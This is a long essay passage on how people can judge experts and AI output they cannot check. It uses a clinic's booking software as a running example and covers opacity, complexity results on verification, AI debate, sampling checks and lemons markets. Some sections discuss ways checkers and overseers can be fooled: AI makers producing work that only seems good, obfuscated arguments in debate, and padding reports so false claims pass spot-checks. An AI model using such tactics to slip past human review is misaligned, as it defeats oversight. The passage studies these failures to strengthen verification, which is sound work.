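The clinic's remaining option is to check Maria's track record by telephoning her earlier clients. Levy accepts that track records can help someone choose between two mechanics, but only up to a point. If new brake pads work, the driver can tell that the mechanic knew how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, Maria's clients can report that their programs run, but probably not whether strangers have been reading their records.

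Levy accepts that people use these kinds of evidence, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a climate-sceptic institute will trust the people it employs, just as someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust their staff, and both have checked credentials. A person who starts by trusting the wrong institutions will not correct that mistake by checking more carefully.

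This is persuasive about the disputes that Levy mainly discusses, such as those over climate change and Covid, where one side may be working hard to mislead, but less so about the clinic. Levy argues that if a track record could settle a lasting dispute, people would already have used it to do so. Maria and Paul's disagreement, however, is new and no industry is paying to prolong it, so a few telephone calls could well settle part of it. Goldman's evidence seems well worth collecting when the clinic's staff can see the results for themselves, though Levy's objection looks right about matters such as security, where they can't.

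Levy would instead put the effort into institutions that make trustworthy sources easier to recognise. When trade grew beyond people who knew one another, buyers and sellers came to depend on trade associations and stock exchanges rather than personal reputation, and he wants something similar for expert advice. For the clinic, the quality of software auditors would matter more than how well the receptionist questions programmers.

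### Fields that outsiders cannot test

How well a novice can judge experts depends a good deal on the field. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if ordinary adults can see whether its experts succeed. Anyone can test an axe-thrower by asking them to hit a target. People outside aeronautical engineering cannot judge an engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. That gives them a reason to trust the profession as a whole, and therefore the licences it grants.

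A field is subtle if outsiders have no such test. Nguyen cannot tell a good proof in number theory from machine-made nonsense, or judge a claim in particle physics. But nuclear engineers depend on particle physics, and everyone can see that reactors and bombs work, so he can trust the physicists indirectly. He calls a subtle field a cognitive island if it lacks this kind of link to an obvious field. In such a field, only experts can recognise other experts. He suggests morality and art appreciation as the most likely examples.

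Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful on a cognitive island, because people with some ability of their own can pick advisers who are better than they are. Other philosophers have concluded that it is useless there, because those who need it cannot find it. Nguyen thinks the danger is for people whose judgement is already bad, because they will choose bad advisers, who will make it worse. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

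Booking software is mostly an obvious field, since the clinic can see whether patients turn up at the right time. Its security is much subtler, but perhaps not a cognitive island. If Paul is right that the program is insecure, he may be able to prove it by showing the receptionist her own patient list on his phone. But if he tries for a day and fails, the program may be secure or he may be bad at breaking into programs, so the clinic still has to judge his skill.

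A milder version of the echo chamber could also arise. A doctor who thinks that security is all about strong passwords might hire a consultant who talks a lot about passwords, and become more confident in that belief. Nguyen calls a field that is hard for outsiders to check, but not quite isolated, a cognitive swamp. He suggests high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example, and software security may be another.

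### When nobody understands the system

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests that people could use AI systems they cannot follow in much the way that laymen use experts. But Hardwig's expert has evidence that the layman lacks, whereas even the developers of an AI system may not have such evidence.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks this is a serious gap. She starts from a view common among philosophers of science, that scientists have to trust one another because they cannot check everything their colleagues do. On this view, trust has a moral side, because a colleague who fakes data betrays the people who used it in a way that a breaking rope does not betray a climber. The view also allows scientists to use instruments they do not understand, as long as somebody does understand the instrument and can answer for it. Someone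 who trusts a telescope is then trusting the people who designed and built it.

Systems that learn from examples do not fit this account. Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process "essentially opaque" to a person if human limits make it impossible for that person to know every step that matters. Boge and Paul Grünke call a process "fundamentally opaque" if no one at all could know every such step. Koskinen argues that if even the developers cannot follow how an image classifier gets from a picture to a label, nobody can take full and informed responsibility for what it does, so other scientists have nobody to trust. She describes researchers who printed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. A scientist would notice if the classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might well miss a less ridiculous mistake.

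She also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could count as a single extended agent, as Otto and his notebook might, with the human taking responsibility for both. She doubts that this helps, because Otto automatically accepts what is written in his notebook, while computer scientists do not and should not accept an opaque system's results that way. People's own thinking is partly hidden from them too, but scientists judge a claim by a public justification that others can examine, rather than by how it occurred to someone. An opaque system may not provide such a justification.

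Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that nobody needs to understand the system, as long as researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable for the purpose in question and those researchers deserve trust. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Living with Uncertainty*, another reply to Koskinen, adds that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even when only humans do the research.

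Ortmann seems right that careful testers can take the place of designers who understand. Responsibility does not always require full understanding either. A drug company can answer for a drug without knowing exactly how it works, and a hospital answers for its surgeons without knowing what they are thinking. But the designer of a telescope can explain why it should work on a star nobody has looked at yet, while a tester can only report how often the classifier was right on the test pictures and then argue that new pictures will be similar enough. In the clinic's case, there may be nobody who has tested the program properly, and then Ortmann's condition fails just as Koskinen's does.

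Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, rejects the view that Koskinen starts from. He says that trusting a colleague means assuming she has good reasons for what she reports, while relying on her means assuming only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on hitters in this sense. Even Ty Cobb, one of the best hitters in the game's history, had a career batting average of only .366, so his manager could rely on him to hit but would have been foolish to trust him to. Similarly, a scientist can treat a colleague's result as possibly right and keep looking for confirmation.

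This works well for people who can try again. Machery's other example is a lost hiker who follows a stranger's uncertain directions and asks the next person too. A baseball team also has other hitters. But the clinic has only one list of patients, and if the program exposes it, asking again won't help. People can therefore act on work they only half believe in when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to notice. Otherwise, they need a good test or something closer to what Machery calls trust.

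### Which record counts

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) defend a theory they call computational reliabilism, which says that a person is justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to yield true results. They also expect people to have reasons for thinking the process reliable. These can come from testing the system and comparing its results with known ones, from seeing whether small changes upset the results, from its past successes and failures, and from the judgement of experts. None of this requires anyone to follow every step inside the system.

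Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, find two faults in the theory. One is that it treats reliability as a property of the computer, when what matters is whether its user ends up with true beliefs. They give the example of a rescue robot that searches dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory, and whose screen might show the label "door, 100%". A new user may take this to mean there is no doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful.

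The difference can be large. Suppose that two people use the same robot, which labels objects correctly in 99 per cent of well-lit rooms and 60 per cent of dim ones, and that nine rooms in ten are well lit. Over a thousand rooms, a user who believes every label forms 1,000 beliefs, of which 951, or 95.1 per cent, are true. A user who ignores the labels in dim rooms forms 900 beliefs, of which 891, or 99 per cent, are true.

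These invented figures also illustrate the generality problem, which philosophers have long raised about theories of this kind. Every result belongs to many records at once. For a police officer in a dim room, the figure of 95.1 per cent is misleading and 60 per cent is much more useful. But one could narrow the record further, to dim rooms with glass doors, then to those same rooms on a Tuesday, and eventually to this room alone, for which there is no record.

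The clinic must likewise choose which record to judge the AI system by: its programs in general, its booking programs, its booking programs for people who cannot code, or those written by this month's version. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) treats trustworthiness as changing over time, which suggests that old records should count for less. But narrow and recent records contain few cases. Suppose 30 similar clinics have each used such a program for a year and none has had a leak. If the true risk were 9.5 per cent a year, all 30 would still avoid a leak about one time in twenty. Ruling out a risk of 1 per cent with the same confidence takes around 300 clinics without a leak. The record would also count a leak that nobody noticed as a success.

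A reasonable approach is to use the narrowest record that still has plenty of cases, and to split it only where the rate of failure is likely to differ. Lighting plausibly affects image recognition, for example, so a record could be split by lighting but not by day of the week. Knowing which differences matter takes expertise, however, so Levy's objection to Goldman applies here too, because a layman who can read a success rate may not know that it is the wrong one to use.

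Schmidt and Blatt also object that the theory leaves open how reliable is reliable enough. They argue that this depends on the moral stakes, and that one should count different kinds of error separately, because mistaking a cupboard for a door delays a search team by a minute, while failing to recognise a bomb could kill them. Like Levy, they recommend relying on institutions. They think the most important evidence for most users and for the public will be certification by people equipped to assess the whole arrangement, including its users.

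### Replacing one's own judgement or weighing it

Even if the record is good and the user knows it, the user must still decide what to do with their own opinion. Linda Zagzebski has argued that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. The main argument for this is that if the authority is right more often than the person, mixing in the person's own opinion can only make them wrong more often. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this view to AI systems that are more accurate than human experts, and rejects it.

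In a made-up case, an AI system is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis 95 per cent of the time and a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The doctor will be right 70 per cent of the time if she follows her own view whenever they disagree, and 95 per cent of the time if she always follows the system. If she weighs the two opinions correctly, she will still follow the system every time, because it is right in 89 per cent of disagreements. But she will know that a disagreement raises the chance that the system is wrong from 5 per cent to 11 per cent, which might justify another blood test.

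Someone who correctly weighs the system's advice against her own judgement does at least as well as someone who simply defers to it, and does better if she knows something about the patient that the system does not. The argument for replacing one's judgement with the system's must therefore be that people weigh badly, which may well be true but has to be tested by experiment.

Lange has other objections to replacement. Users may assume that an accurate system has already taken their own reasons into account. They may also keep relying on a bad source, because an AI system does not show the hesitation or incoherence by which people recognise a bad human expert. And if they replace their own reasons with the verdict of a system that gives none, they are left with no reasons at all. The last two objections apply better to an image classifier than to a current chatbot, which readily expresses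 doubts and gives reasons, although these may not reflect how it got its answer.

In Lange's own account, users should defer to a sufficiently reliable system unless the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. In ordinary cases, this comes close to the view that Lange rejects, and the two differ mostly in these exceptions.

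The clinic can judge only some of these exceptions. If the AI system recommends fifteen minutes for every appointment, the doctors should overrule it, because they know about first visits and its recommendation may not account for them. If it reports that the patient list is secure, they are unlikely to know of any recurring errors in its security advice, but they can at least ask whether anyone has validated it on that subject.

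### Knowing that something works and understanding why

Hardwig describes a physicist with unsurpassed credentials telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. Hardwig believes it, and may even know it, but he has no idea what it means. Much of what people know about technology is similar. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without agreeing on how it works.

Some philosophers think that science in particular requires more than this. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues instead that an opaque system's predictions can be scientific knowledge. Mathematicians had a similar dispute about the proof of the four-colour theorem, which depended on more cases than anyone could check by hand. Whatever counts as knowledge, the practical question is what people can do with a result if they know only that it is correct.

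People can do a great deal with programs they don't understand. A clinic with good evidence that its program books appointments correctly can rely on it to book them. Understanding the code would add little on an ordinary day, and the clinic would still need to test the program, since programmers who understand their code still write bugs.

Understanding becomes important when conditions differ from those in the record. If the clinic opens a second branch, the program's record at one branch is no longer enough to establish whether it will work. Someone who understands the program may be able to predict that it will mix up the two branches' appointments because it stores them all in a single calendar. Without such a person, the clinic has to test the program again from the beginning. Repairs also require understanding, because someone who knows only that the program worked until yesterday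 cannot tell which line to change.

The person who relies on a piece of work need not be the one who understands it. A clinic, for example, can leave the understanding to a programmer, and perhaps to an AI system if its explanations hold up when someone acts on them. But somebody needs to be able to supply the understanding when it is needed, and others need to be able to tell it from a fluent imitation. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns that some of the risks AI poses to scientific understanding will probably not have purely technical solutions.

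People need to understand results more often in research than in booking, because researchers use results to decide what to try next. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, discussing remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao, argues that some answers are fragile if they come without steps people can survey, and that at the frontier of research somebody very skilled has to check them. People who are owed an explanation also need reasons. If a program refuses a patient an urgent appointment, the patient may fairly want to know why, and saying that the program is usually right hardly answers the question.

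One-time decisions are harder still. If the clinic is going to move all its records to a new system overnight and delete the old ones, it can't check how the same plan has worked before. The clinic can look at similar moves elsewhere, rehearse the move on a copy, or keep the old records for a while. If it can do none of these, somebody has to be able to follow the reasons for the plan and judge them.

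## Mathematical results on when checking is easier than making

Judging a plan or a program can be easier or harder than making one. Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Computer scientists have proved much about these differences, and some of their methods let a weak checker test work far beyond its own ability.

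### Problems whose answers are quick to check

Suppose the clinic wants to divide 60 patients among three waiting rooms and has a list of pairs who must not sit together, because one might infect the other. Anyone can check a proposed arrangement by going down the list, but finding one that works can be much harder. There are 3⁶⁰ possible arrangements, or about 4 × 10²⁸. Clever methods avoid trying most of them, but nobody knows a method that is quick for every list.

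This problem belongs to a class called NP. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines the class by means of a test R, which takes a question w and a proposed certificate y. If L is the set of questions whose correct answer is yes, then L is in NP if there is a quick test R and a fixed number k such that, for every w,

w ∈ L ⟺ there is a y with |y| ≤ |w|^k for which R(w, y) holds

Here |w| and |y| are the lengths of the question and the certificate. For the waiting rooms, w is the list of pairs, y is an arrangement of the patients, and R is the check that goes down the list. "Quick" means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer this quickly without a certificate.

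Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can answer the question quickly can ignore the certificate. So checking an answer to a yes-or-no question need never be much harder than finding it. If P is not equal to NP, as most complexity theorists believe, checking is sometimes much easier. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026).

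A proof that P is not equal to NP would have limited consequences for delegation. It could not show that checking is easy in general, because NP contains only problems whose answers are quick to check. It would also leave open how hard the clinic's own list is, because a problem counts as hard if some inputs are hard, and Cook points out that a fast method might still work on most inputs. The definition of "quick" includes programs that need n¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish even for n = 10.

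Hundreds of papers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had found a faster method. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the method is still too slow to put 3-SAT in P, and that outside experts had yet to examine the proof, though a proof-checking program had accepted it. If the proof holds up, the gap between finding a solution and checking one is narrower than those papers assumed. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes, this does not imply P ≠ NP.

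### Checking a calculation without redoing it

Some tasks don't require such a proof, because a known check already takes much less computation than any practical way of doing the work. One example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or a billion in total when n = 1,000.

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for such products. Suppose someone claims that A times B is C. The checker makes a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is correct, the two final lists are the same. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, so one test takes three million.

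For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed one has 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43) and the check misses the mistake. If r is (0, 1), one side gives (22, 50) and the other (22, 51), which exposes it. Two of the four possible lists expose the mistake.

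A wrong answer of any size fails the test at least half the time. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry. Whatever the other digits of r are, changing the digit that multiplies this entry changes (AB − C)r, so at most one of the digit's two values can make it zero. The chance that a wrong product passes 20 independent tests is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications.

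Recomputing 60,000 of the million entries would also take 60 million multiplications, but it would find a single wrong entry only 6 per cent of the time. Freivalds' test does much better because each run of it involves every entry.

The checker doesn't need to judge who did the multiplication, so this check is entirely output-focused. She has to choose r after she receives the answer, because a dishonest maker who knew r in advance could prepare a wrong product that passes.

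Faster ways of multiplying matrices reduce the work saved by checking a product instead of recomputing it. According to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*, multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows takes 1,073,741,824 multiplications by the schoolbook method but only 282,475,249 by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Checking the product with twenty tests would take about 63 million. Many mathematicians thought that multiplying matrices with n rows might eventually take hardly more than n² steps, in which case checking would save little.

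In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this is impossible because any method needs at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions. The proof still needed thorough review, and Xataka notes that OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers in October over a sign error. Even if correct, the proof would guarantee very little at ordinary sizes. For n = 1,000, the minimum is about 2.8 million multiplications, far fewer than the 20 tests take. The minimum exceeds the tests' total only when the matrices have more than about 207 million rows. For now, the test saves work because the practical ways of multiplying matrices are slow, and nobody has proved that they have to be slow.

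### Products that are easier to make than to recognise

Multiplying the primes 1,009 and 2,003 by hand takes about a minute and gives 2,021,027. Someone who sees only 2,021,027 and wants to know whether it is the product of two primes may have to try 169 primes to find one that divides it. Multiplying is still easy when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, but nobody has published a quick way for an ordinary computer to find the factors, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on that difficulty.

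Checking becomes easy if the maker hands over the two primes along with the product. The checker then only has to multiply them and run quick tests to confirm that they are prime. So it can be worth asking a delegate for the working as well as the result, even when only the result is needed.

A more extreme case is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a single word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that gives its own code to the tester and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, looping forever if the tester predicts it will halt and stopping if the tester predicts it will run forever. The tester would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist.

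John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, used this case in 2022 to argue against the idea that people can delegate work to AI systems because checking is generally easier than making. He thinks checking seems generally easier because people look at problems in NP, which are by definition the problems whose answers are easy to check.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a customer does not have to judge every possible product. A customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one only slightly higher can ask for a taller pile instead of finding better measuring instruments. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one, he can ask for a program that is easier to judge.

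Wentworth answered that this is less comforting if the maker may be looking for products that seem plainly good but aren't. He also doubted the everyday examples, arguing that people find reviewing a paper easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing a mistake carried the death penalty, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

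Christiano seems right about the halting case. People can often avoid a hard checking problem by accepting only a limited range of products. Many websites, for example, accept only a simpler markup from users because harmful code is hard to rule out in raw HTML. The clinic could likewise insist that every loop in its program have a fixed maximum number of repetitions. The program would then be certain to halt, and booking software would lose little or nothing from the restriction.

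But refusing a product works only if a plainly good one can eventually be had. It is much less clear what a plainly secure booking program would look like, or whether the clinic could afford one. And a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough only if the buyer can survive the frauds he misses, or the maker is deterred by the risk of getting caught.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Christiano also argued that AI systems could help the customer check code by reporting security problems. He said it is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of code has such a problem, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. He had looked at entries to a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

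Wentworth was not reassured. He argued that people would mostly fail to notice any flaws that were hard to recognise even after someone had pointed them out, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence against such flaws. Christiano answered that people can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that a person who claims to have found a weakness can settle the matter by attacking the system. That is a good answer for security holes, but it would not help with a flaw that nobody can safely demonstrate.

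Their exchange concerned reports that something is wrong. Someone about to use a program wants to know that nothing is wrong, which is a much larger claim. Suppose the clinic's program has 20 settings that can each be on or off, which makes 1,048,576 combinations. If one combination deletes appointments, anyone who knows which one can demonstrate the fault in a minute. Testing every combination to show that none deletes appointments, at a minute each, would take about two years without a break.

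Claims that some case fails are in NP if each case is quick to test, because the failing case is the certificate. Claims that no case fails are in the class coNP, and most computer scientists think that many of them have no short certificate. Cook gives the example of logical formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. If NP and coNP are different, no formal proof system has a short proof for every such formula. Even if a program was correct, the proof of correctness that a clinic demanded might then be far too long to write.

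Still, some claims of this kind are easy to confirm. A person could check that 2,021,027 has no divisor between 2 and 1,000 by trying all 999 cases. But anyone who knows that the number is 1,009 times 2,003, and that both are prime, can see at once that it has no divisor in that range. Cook uses this kind of certificate to show that such claims about divisors are also in NP. A program can sometimes have a similar structure that rules out a whole class of mistakes at once, but its makers have to build that structure in, and the checker has to know what to look for.

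### Questioning a stronger helper

Another way to confirm that something never fails is to question someone who claims to know. In an interactive proof, a weak checker asks a much stronger helper a series of unpredictable questions, and the helper's answers expose a false claim even though the checker could not have worked out the truth alone.

A colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him. A friend says that one is red and the other green. To test her, he puts his hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the socks, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the socks were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

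The same idea works for very large calculations. Suppose a formula g gives 1 for every combination of settings that fails and 0 for every other combination. Then there is no flaw exactly when the values of g add up to 0. A helper can prove a claim about this total without the checker having to add up a million values.

A small example with two settings, x and y, shows how. Let g(x, y) = 3x + 2xy + y. The values for the four combinations of 0 and 1 are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the true total is 10. A dishonest helper says the total is 12.

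The checker asks for the total over y only, written as a formula in x. The true formula is 8x + 1, which gives 1 and 9 for the two values of x, and these add up to 10. The lying helper needs a formula whose values add up to 12, so he sends 8x + 2. The checker then picks a random number for x, say 5, and asks him to defend his formula's value there, which is 42. The true value is 41, so he has to keep lying. A random x will usually lead to this, because two different straight lines agree at one point at most.

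With x fixed at 5, the checker asks for a formula in y. The true formula is 11y + 15, but the lying helper sends 12y + 15, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 42. The checker picks another random number, y = 7. The helper's formula gives 99, but the checker works out g(5, 7) herself and gets 92, so she knows the helper has lied.

With 20 settings, the checker goes through 20 rounds instead of a million values. If she picks each number at random from a million possibilities and the formula is as simple as this one, a liar escapes at most about 20 times in a million. Carsten Lund and colleagues devised this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir built on it to show that a quick checker can confirm the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP and coNP.

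Shamir's theorem allows the helper unlimited computing power, and the hardest problems might require enormous amounts of it. The method also needs a formula that the checker can evaluate at numbers such as 5 and 7, which don't correspond to real settings. Nobody has such a formula for judging whether a letter to a patient is tactful.

### Debate between two helpers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for questions settled by human judgement. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which was more truthful and useful, and the developers train both systems to win.

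Chess illustrates why debate might work. The claim that White can force a win from a given position covers every reply Black might make at every move, which is far more than anyone can read. But if two perfect players disagree about the claim, the result of a single game from that position shows who was right. Similarly, in a debate, the opponent attacks the step he thinks is weakest, and the judge has to look only at that step.

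Irving and his co-authors mathematically compared judging a single answer with judging a debate. A judge who works in polynomial time can settle questions in NP when given one answer with its supporting evidence, and any question in PSPACE when two debaters play perfectly. In a small experiment, they used an image classifier as the judge and gave it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debaters chose them.

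All this depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described an important exception, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater presents an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither he nor anyone else knows which. His honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false, but she has to name the bad step. If she picks one at random, the judge will find it sound 999 times in 1,000, and she will look like the liar. The judge can't simply reject every long argument, because some true conclusions may have only long arguments in their favour. A flaw may be easy to confirm once found, but that doesn't help if neither debater can find it.

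In the original theorem, an honest debater might need an astronomical amount of computation to win. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed that under different rules she can win with a moderate amount, even against a liar who uses far more. Their result covers questions that someone could settle with a series of computations and human judgements short enough to write out in full.

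In 2025, the same three researchers proposed rules under which the honest side does not have to find the bad step. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose a claim whose estimate it disputes, and the debate continues there. For the 1,000-step argument, the estimator could give each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37 per cent, so the argument does not establish its conclusion, and a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is cannot identify an estimate to dispute.

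The proof assumes that small changes in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion, which excludes arguments like the 1,000-step example. If the estimator had said 99.99 per cent for each step instead of 99.9, the chance that all 1,000 steps are true would have been about 90 per cent, and few people could say which of the two estimates is better. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about conclusions that rest on several separate lines of support than about those that need every step in a long argument to be true. It also assumes that the judge gets the small steps right, and only experiments can show how often people do.

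### Checking a sample

Someone without a helper or a clever test can still check part of a product. Suppose an AI system writes a report with 100 claims, two of which are false, and a reader checks ten at random. The chance that she finds neither false claim is (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or about 81 per cent. If she first thought the report was equally likely to have no false claims or two, finding none in her sample should raise her confidence that it has none only from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent.

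Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, turn this into a general model. A report has n claims. If it is unreliable, f of them are false or unsupported. A reader checks b claims at random, and the report passes if all of those are sound. An unreliable report then passes with probability

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims out of n. If p is the probability beforehand that the report is reliable, the probability after it passes is

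PVP = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

They call this the Predictive Value of Pass. By solving for b, a reader can find the smallest number of claims she must check to reach a given level of confidence. For a report of 100 claims with two possible errors and even odds beforehand, the formula gives these numbers:

| Confidence wanted after a pass | Claims to check out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 50 |
| 90 per cent | 67 |
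| 95 per cent | 77 |
| 99 per cent | 90 |

How much confidence a reader needs depends on the stakes. In the model, she should accept a report that passes if the PVP is at least L / (V + L), where V is the value of accepting a reliable report and L is the loss from accepting an unreliable one. If L is four times V, she needs 80 per cent confidence and has to check half the claims.

Checking a small sample is much more likely to reveal errors when they are common. If 20 of the 100 claims were false instead of two, a report would pass a check of ten claims less than 10 per cent of the time, and passing would raise the reader's confidence in it from 50 to about 91 per cent. So as AI systems make fewer mistakes, a spot-check of the same size becomes a less reliable way to find out whether a particular report has any.

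Longer reports have the same effect. Bańka and Chudziak assembled artificial reports from statements that other researchers had already labelled as supported or not, and checked five statements in each. When they added true statements around two bad ones, lengthening the reports from 10 statements to 80, the share of unreliable reports that passed rose from 22 to 88 per cent and the PVP fell from 82 to 53 per cent. Padding a report with true claims can therefore help a maker get a false one past a busy reader.

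These experiments used the labels as a perfect checker and sampled at random, so they mostly confirm the arithmetic. They do not show how mistakes are distributed in reports that AI systems actually write. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that real claims differ in importance and that real errors may be correlated. Either might help a reader who knows the subject, because she can check the most important claims first or look where mistakes usually cluster.

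In 1992, a group of computer scientists proved that anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker who reads a few randomly chosen places will probably notice if it is wrong, however long the proof is. The rewriting spreads the effect of any mistake over much of the text, much as Freivalds' test brings every entry into every comparison. Nobody knows how to do this for a report in ordinary language.

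Even if every item is checked, a checker that sometimes accepts false ones can become useless as new discoveries get rarer, although its error rate stays the same. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that keeps proposing discoveries and a checker that filters them. Suppose the checker accepts every genuine discovery and 1 per cent of the falsehoods. If 100,000 proposals include 10,000 new discoveries and 90,000 falsehoods, it accepts 900 falsehoods, about 8 per cent of what it adds to the collection. Later, when the easy discoveries have run out, 100,000 proposals might include only 100 new discoveries, along with 90,000 falsehoods and 9,900 repeats. The checker again accepts 900 falsehoods, but they are now 90 per cent of what it adds.

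### Stating what one wants

All these results start from an exact statement of the property being checked, such as that C equals A times B or that a program halts, but people who delegate work often do not have one. Cook notes that a practical method for solving NP problems would let computers find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. He thinks it could also let them design aircraft wings, create physical theories or even compose music, but only to the extent that someone finds an efficient way to recognise a good result.

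Wei makes a similar point about training AI systems. He expects them to solve any solvable task that is easy to verify, and the first property he lists as making a task verifiable is that everyone agrees what a good solution is. He adds that people can make checking easier in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. But whoever writes the tests has to know what to put in them. If the clinic forgot to say that first visits take half an hour, it would probably leave that out of the tests too.

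Mathematicians state their claims very precisely, but they can still end up checking something slightly different. OpenAI published its result on matrix multiplication with a computer-checked formal proof. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the formal proof covers only methods that never divide, whereas the paper's claim covers methods that do. The proof-checking program could not detect this difference because it was never given the paper's claim. Comparing the two statements takes much less work than reading the paper's 111 pages, but it requires someone who understands both statements.

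## Markets in which buyers cannot judge what they buy

Competition protects buyers much less when they cannot tell good products from bad ones. People can taste bread and switch bakers if it is bad, but a clinic that cannot test its booking software may not know to switch companies. Economists have studied what can make up for this.

### How bad products drive out good ones

Akerlof's classic paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) used the example of second-hand cars to show that buyers' ignorance of quality can stop people from trading even when every trade would benefit both sides.

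In a version of Akerlof's model with dollar figures, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Owners know what their own cars are worth, but buyers know only the average value of the cars for sale. At a price of $1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars keep them. The rest are worth an average of $750 to their owners and $1,125 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,500. If the price falls to $1,125, more owners withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth an average of only about $844 to buyers. At any price, the cars for sale are worth less than that price to buyers on average, so no cars are sold. If all the cars had changed hands, the gain would have averaged $500 per car. Akerlof counts such lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

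Whether the market collapses depends on how much more the cars are worth to buyers than to their owners. If each car were worth more than twice as much to a buyer as to its owner, every owner could sell at $2,000, because the average car would be worth more than that to buyers. A clinic that cannot make software may likewise value it enough to keep buying, even if much of what it buys is mediocre.

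The collapse also requires sellers to know more than buyers. If the owners also knew only the average, they would accept anything above $1,000, and buyers would pay up to $1,500. A programmer who passes on AI-written code without reading it may know little more about it than the clinic does. People could then keep trading such code, but nobody involved would know which programs were bad.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge even afterwards

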